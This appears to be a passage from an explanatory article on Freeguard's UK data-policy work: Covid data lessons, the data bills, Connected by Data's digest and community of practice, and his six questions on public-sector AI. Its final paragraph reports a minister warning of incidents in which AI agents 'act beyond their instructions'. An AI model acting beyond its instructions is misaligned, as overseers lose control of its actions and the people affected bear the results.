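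The briefing of 18 March is evidence against relying on speed alone, because ministers lacked basic figures when they most needed them. But much of what Freeguard wanted, such as common definitions, agreed rules and tested connections between systems, can be done without holding patients' records in advance. Government could do that work first and still decide against a permanent store.

The Inquiry reported on 20 November 2025. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Hallett (2025) made the importance of data one of five key lessons for future emergencies, alongside planning, a clear strategy, acting quickly and working together. This fits Freeguard's evidence, but Diamond and others had also told her about problems with data, so the lesson can't be credited to him alone. Her recommendations there come under six chapters, on subjects such as scientific advice and public communications, and no chapter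 is specifically about data.

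## Connected by Data and his views on AI in government

Freeguard and Shepley had asked ministers to keep several safeguards that the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have removed. Freeguard also worked on the Bill with other organisations as policy associate at Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI.

### The Bill and the Data Policy Digest

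His job was to help coordinate civil society groups that wanted to change the Bill. He set out some of their concerns to MPs in December 2023, in evidence to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Transforming the UK's Evidence Base* (2023). They feared that the Bill would remove those safeguards and make it harder for people to find out how an organisation was using their data. The government had also added 150 pages of amendments that the Commons had no chance to scrutinise. One amendment appeared to let a future government change the rules on direct marketing in the run-up to an election.

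The Bill fell when the 2024 general election was called, and the new Labour government introduced a revised version that October. Wilkins (2025), in *The Data (Use and Access) Bill is introduced*, noted that it left out the earlier plans on impact assessments, access requests and data protection officers. The revised Bill became law on 19 June 2025. The campaigners got much of what they had asked for, though this may be due more to the change of government than to their campaign.

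Connected by Data started the *Data Policy Digest* in 2023 to track the Bill and other developments in data policy, including plans to regulate AI. Freeguard's address for comments replaced a colleague's from the fifth edition, that summer, so he may have taken over then. He mixed parliamentary detail with jokes about how much of it there was. During the 2024 election campaign, he said he could do with several drinks after reading five manifestos in a week. His new year's resolution for 2024 was to make the Digest shorter and more frequent. It did become more frequent, with 17 editions that year after ten in 2023, but by the 26th he was complaining about the length again.

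The Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust, which funds campaigns for political reform, paid for the Digest. It also paid for the group's work with the Data and AI Civil Society Network, where campaigners share information and plan joint action. In the 28th edition, in January 2025, Freeguard announced that the latest funding application had failed and that the Digest would not continue in the same form. He later produced a shorter 29th edition, mostly about Parliament and government, while the group looked for lasting funding. No later edition appears on the Digest's page.

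The network kept going with less support. In *Why we're winding up in 2027*, Tennison (2026) put its membership at almost 150, but she was struggling to persuade others to lead it or even do its basic administration. Many organisations benefit from this kind of work, but it is hard to get any one of them to pay for it. Freeguard had described the same problem with shared datasets inside government.

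### What he told MPs

The committee was studying how officials produce statistics and analysis. Freeguard appeared on 5 December 2023 alongside Reema Patel, head of deliberative engagement at the research company Ipsos.

John McDonnell, a Labour MP, asked why community engagement mattered. Freeguard argued that individual consent was not enough, because much of the value of data comes from combining it. Combining thousands of patients' records, for example, may make it clear where a health service is failing, which is hard to tell from one record. Decisions based on those records can affect whole neighbourhoods, including people whose records weren't used. Freeguard wanted ways for groups to discuss such uses, from user research to citizens' assemblies, depending on the project and its stage. He expected this to build trust, and to produce better results because communities often know things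 about their data that officials don't.

Freeguard had spoken to people who discussed the Digital Economy Act with the public while government was developing it. They found that people were more likely to say "Yes, but" or "Maybe" than no. Patel said that people in the public discussions she had worked on similarly accepted data sharing if there were clear safeguards and society benefited. This is encouraging for any officials who worry that the public will refuse, but people who agree to spend time discussing data law may be more open to persuasion than those who don't.

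One project can also undermine good public engagement on another. Freeguard described a team that had assessed the risks of sharing data during the pandemic and consulted the public. Its members then saw a news story suggesting that NHS Test and Trace might share data with the police, despite a promise that it would not. They had nothing to do with Test and Trace, but they feared that people would stop trusting their service too.

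Freeguard also warned that government had so many definitions of data ethics that an official could choose whichever suited the project. He preferred the UK Statistics Authority's approach, in which researchers consider how they should use data as well as how they could. Some campaigners call this the "Jurassic Park test".

He commented briefly on the AI Safety Summit, which the UK had hosted a month earlier. He acknowledged its diplomatic successes but thought it had focused too narrowly on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and had neglected the benefits and harms of systems already in use. He thought this focus had excluded groups with something valuable to add. He did not say how likely he thought an existential catastrophe was.

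Connected by Data had tried to fill part of that gap by running a People's Panel on AI, made up of members of the public chosen by lot, around the time of the summit. The panel recommended a continuing national conversation about AI.

### A network for officials and practitioners

Freeguard then worked on a project, funded by the Mohn Westlake Foundation, to help public bodies involve people in decisions about data and AI. Connected by Data's *Giving communities a powerful say in public sector data and AI projects* set out plans for case studies, practical workshops and a network where practitioners could learn from one another. Freeguard led the network, known as the community of practice, which met online 17 times between July 2024 and March 2026.

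Most of the speakers had run public engagement projects. According to Connected by Data's *Data and AI Public Engagement Community of Practice* (2026), one described a public dialogue for the Home Office on AI in policing. Participants considered using AI to answer non-urgent calls, find patterns in datasets and predict crime. Another speaker had worked with ten-year-olds who helped develop a game about how others should use their health data.

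Rachel Astall of Beam, which makes an AI tool that transcribes social care conversations, presented a public consultation led by Nesta. In it, 74% of participants agreed that the tool's benefits outweighed its risks, and they worried most about mistakes and staff relying on it too much. But Anna Beckett, a Connected by Data associate who evaluates such exercises, had told an earlier meeting that AI sceptics often stay away from them or drop out. If that happened here, the 74% figure would be higher than actual public support.

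Members kept asking how to make sure decision-makers acted on what the public told them. The best example of decision-makers doing so came from Freeguard's colleagues, who worked with the Department for Education in autumn 2025. More than 1,000 students in 23 schools and other settings discussed generative AI. Fay Skevington, who leads on AI at the department, said in Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26* that the students' views "directly informed" the department's new safety standards for generative AI products.

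The community of practice had more trouble reaching the civil servants it was meant to help. Connected by Data's *The future of the Data and AI Public Engagement Community of Practice* (2026) is unsigned but almost certainly by Freeguard, since its author also helps run Data Bites. He described getting civil servants to attend as a "struggle" and blamed staff cuts, changed working patterns and a government ban on civil servants speaking at events. He also thought years of dealing with crises had left some officials feeling unable to change anything.

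Only ten of the 565 people on the mailing list answered a survey about the meetings, too few to show much about what the rest thought. They gave the meetings an average of 6.7 out of 10 for usefulness. Several people commented that the discussions were flat, and one often wondered what a civil servant should do with the ideas. Freeguard accepted that more workshops and fewer presentations might have helped.

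The project finished with a conference in Manchester on 6 March 2026. Freeguard (2026), in *Power and participation in public tech*, noted that the venue, the Mechanics Institute, was the birthplace of the Trades Union Congress, which suited an event about workers as well as the public. More than 70 people came, including members of the public and people from government, charities, universities and technology. The organisers spent over half the budget on helping people attend. Emma Darcy, who runs technology for learning at Denbigh High School, told the conference that the students' discussions had changed how her school used AI.

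The community of practice held its last meeting five days later, as the funding was ending, and no other organisation has taken it over. Connected by Data itself plans to close in 2027. Tennison had always intended it to last three to five years, partly so that it could concentrate on one problem without raising money to survive. The 2025–26 annual report still listed Freeguard as its policy associate.

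### Six questions about AI

Freeguard made his fullest public argument about AI in *How To Avoid Concreting Cowpats (And Other AI BS)*, published on 28 October 2025 in The House, a magazine about Parliament. The article is about AI in the public sector, and he wrote it for people who have to judge promises from ministers and technology companies. It does not cover extinction risk or alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He expected some "powerful public benefit use cases" in government, but he wanted people to ask six basic questions first.

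Freeguard began by asking which kind of AI someone means. At an event he chaired in 2018, the first panellist defined AI as using machines and large amounts of data to understand the present and predict the future, the second called it applied statistics, and the third said it was magic. The term now covers chatbots, software that automates routine office work, and agents that carry out tasks with little human involvement. These can go wrong in very different ways, so when a minister promises "AI", officials learn little about what they will need to check.

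Next he asked what problem the AI would solve. Adding technology to a bad process may only help staff do the wrong thing faster, which he compared to concreting cowpats. If the real problem is a lack of money or staff, or departments that don't work together, he thought government should deal with that first. This advice is sensible for bad processes but less convincing for staff shortages, because saving staff time is one of the main reasons to buy such a tool.

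He then asked whether the technology works, and gave examples of serious harm. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, the government used averaged income figures to demand money from benefit claimants, many of whom owed nothing. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, faulty use of algorithms also ruined lives. His UK examples were the algorithm that set exam grades in 2020 and Horizon, the Post Office accounting system whose errors led to the prosecution of innocent people.

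Most of these failures did not involve what people now call AI. Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic, and Horizon was accounting software. They are poor evidence of how well a language model would perform. They are more relevant to his question about accountability, because they show what happens when an institution trusts a computer over the people it accuses.

Freeguard also gave a more topical example, about office work. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and found that it saved some time. But Freeguard reported that it had not raised productivity, because some tasks took longer and staff did others only because they had the tool, effects that a department would miss if it counted only the time saved.

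The question about data continues his earlier work on gaps in official records. He wanted buyers to ask where a system's data comes from and who is missing from it. He said such gaps were one reason facial recognition makes more mistakes with people who aren't white, and recruitment software often discriminates against women and people from ethnic minorities. He also asked whether AI companies had given any say or payment to the people whose work they had scraped.

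On accountability, he asked whether people can see how a system works and challenge its decisions, and whether the system is legal. The Child Poverty Action Group, for example, had questioned whether the digital systems behind Universal Credit complied with the law. He also borrowed five questions that the Labour politician Tony Benn used to ask powerful people, ending with "how can we get rid of you?" That is a good question to ask about a software supplier, because a department may find it very hard to replace a system once its staff depend on it.

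Freeguard listed several kinds of official guidance that could help, including the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format for publishing how public bodies use algorithms. In 2023 he had told MPs that this scheme seemed to have stalled.

Finally, he asked what the people affected think. He cited a report in which the Tony Blair Institute, a strong supporter of AI, called the lack of public trust a "serious problem" for adoption. But he wanted the public to be able to influence how government uses a tool and whether it uses it at all, rather than just be made comfortable with a decision already taken. He also thought that listening could save money, and wrote that deaf organisations had done this for the public sector by pointing out the shortcomings of an AI sign language system.

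### The government's case for moving faster

In January 2025, nine months before the article appeared, ministers argued for much faster adoption of AI. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, proposed that the public sector look for promising tools, pilot them quickly and spread the ones that worked. The same month, the government published its Blueprint for Modern Digital Government, alongside a review that estimated digitisation could bring £45 billion a year in savings and productivity gains.

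Freeguard's views and the action plan's approach have more in common than the article's title suggests. Pilots test whether something works, and Freeguard also wanted evidence and case studies. They differ mainly on what should happen before a pilot. Freeguard wanted officials to question whether AI was the right answer and ask the people affected, while the action plan puts more weight on trying things and learning from them.

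The government's strongest argument is that delay also harms people. If a tool could shorten the wait for a benefit decision, people lose out every month that officials spend discussing it. None of Freeguard's six questions covers what happens if government does nothing. However, most of them take little time to ask, and answering them early costs much less than compensating people after a scandal. A full public consultation takes longer, so it makes most sense for systems that affect people's income, health or liberty.

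Poor data has also proved hard to fix quickly. In September, Data in Government's *connecting data to enable modern digital government* (2026) described officials still working out which shared data could support the Blueprint's aims. The officials found that organisations focused on their own services and struggled to invest in data that would mostly benefit others. Saran's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (2026) had reported in July that Burnham's new government was disbanding the science and technology department, which had published the Blueprint, and that peers were asking about the government's plans for AI.

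### What more capable AI changes

AI agents improved greatly in 2026. This most affects Freeguard's question about whether AI works, because the answer depends on how capable it is. The Copilot evaluation tested a tool more than a year old that mainly helped officials with their own tasks. It provides little evidence about agents that can complete a long piece of work themselves, so departments need new trials. They would still have to check whether the extra work done by agents was worth doing.

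More capable AI partly changes the question of what problem AI will solve. A capable agent might make up for a shortage of staff, which Freeguard had wanted government to deal with first. But it can't make two departments agree on who should pay for a shared dataset. Better systems can cope with messier records, but they can't recover information nobody collected, such as the needs of children who have never been in contact with services.

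Asking which AI someone means is useful however good the technology gets, and it matters more now that some systems take actions as well as write text. An official who reads a chatbot's draft letter can catch a mistake in it, but an agent may already have sent the letter and stopped the payment.

Who is accountable for an AI system and what the people affected think of it do not depend on how capable it is. Even a perfectly accurate system could enforce an unfair rule, and someone would still have to answer for it. The government has also become more concerned about controlling AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament on 12 October that it must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "act beyond their instructions". The minister announced a specialist team to respond to such incidents and said government could not rely only on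 AI companies to assess the risks. Freeguard had likewise told officials to ask suppliers for evidence, though he was writing about everyday public services and Narayan was speaking mainly about security.
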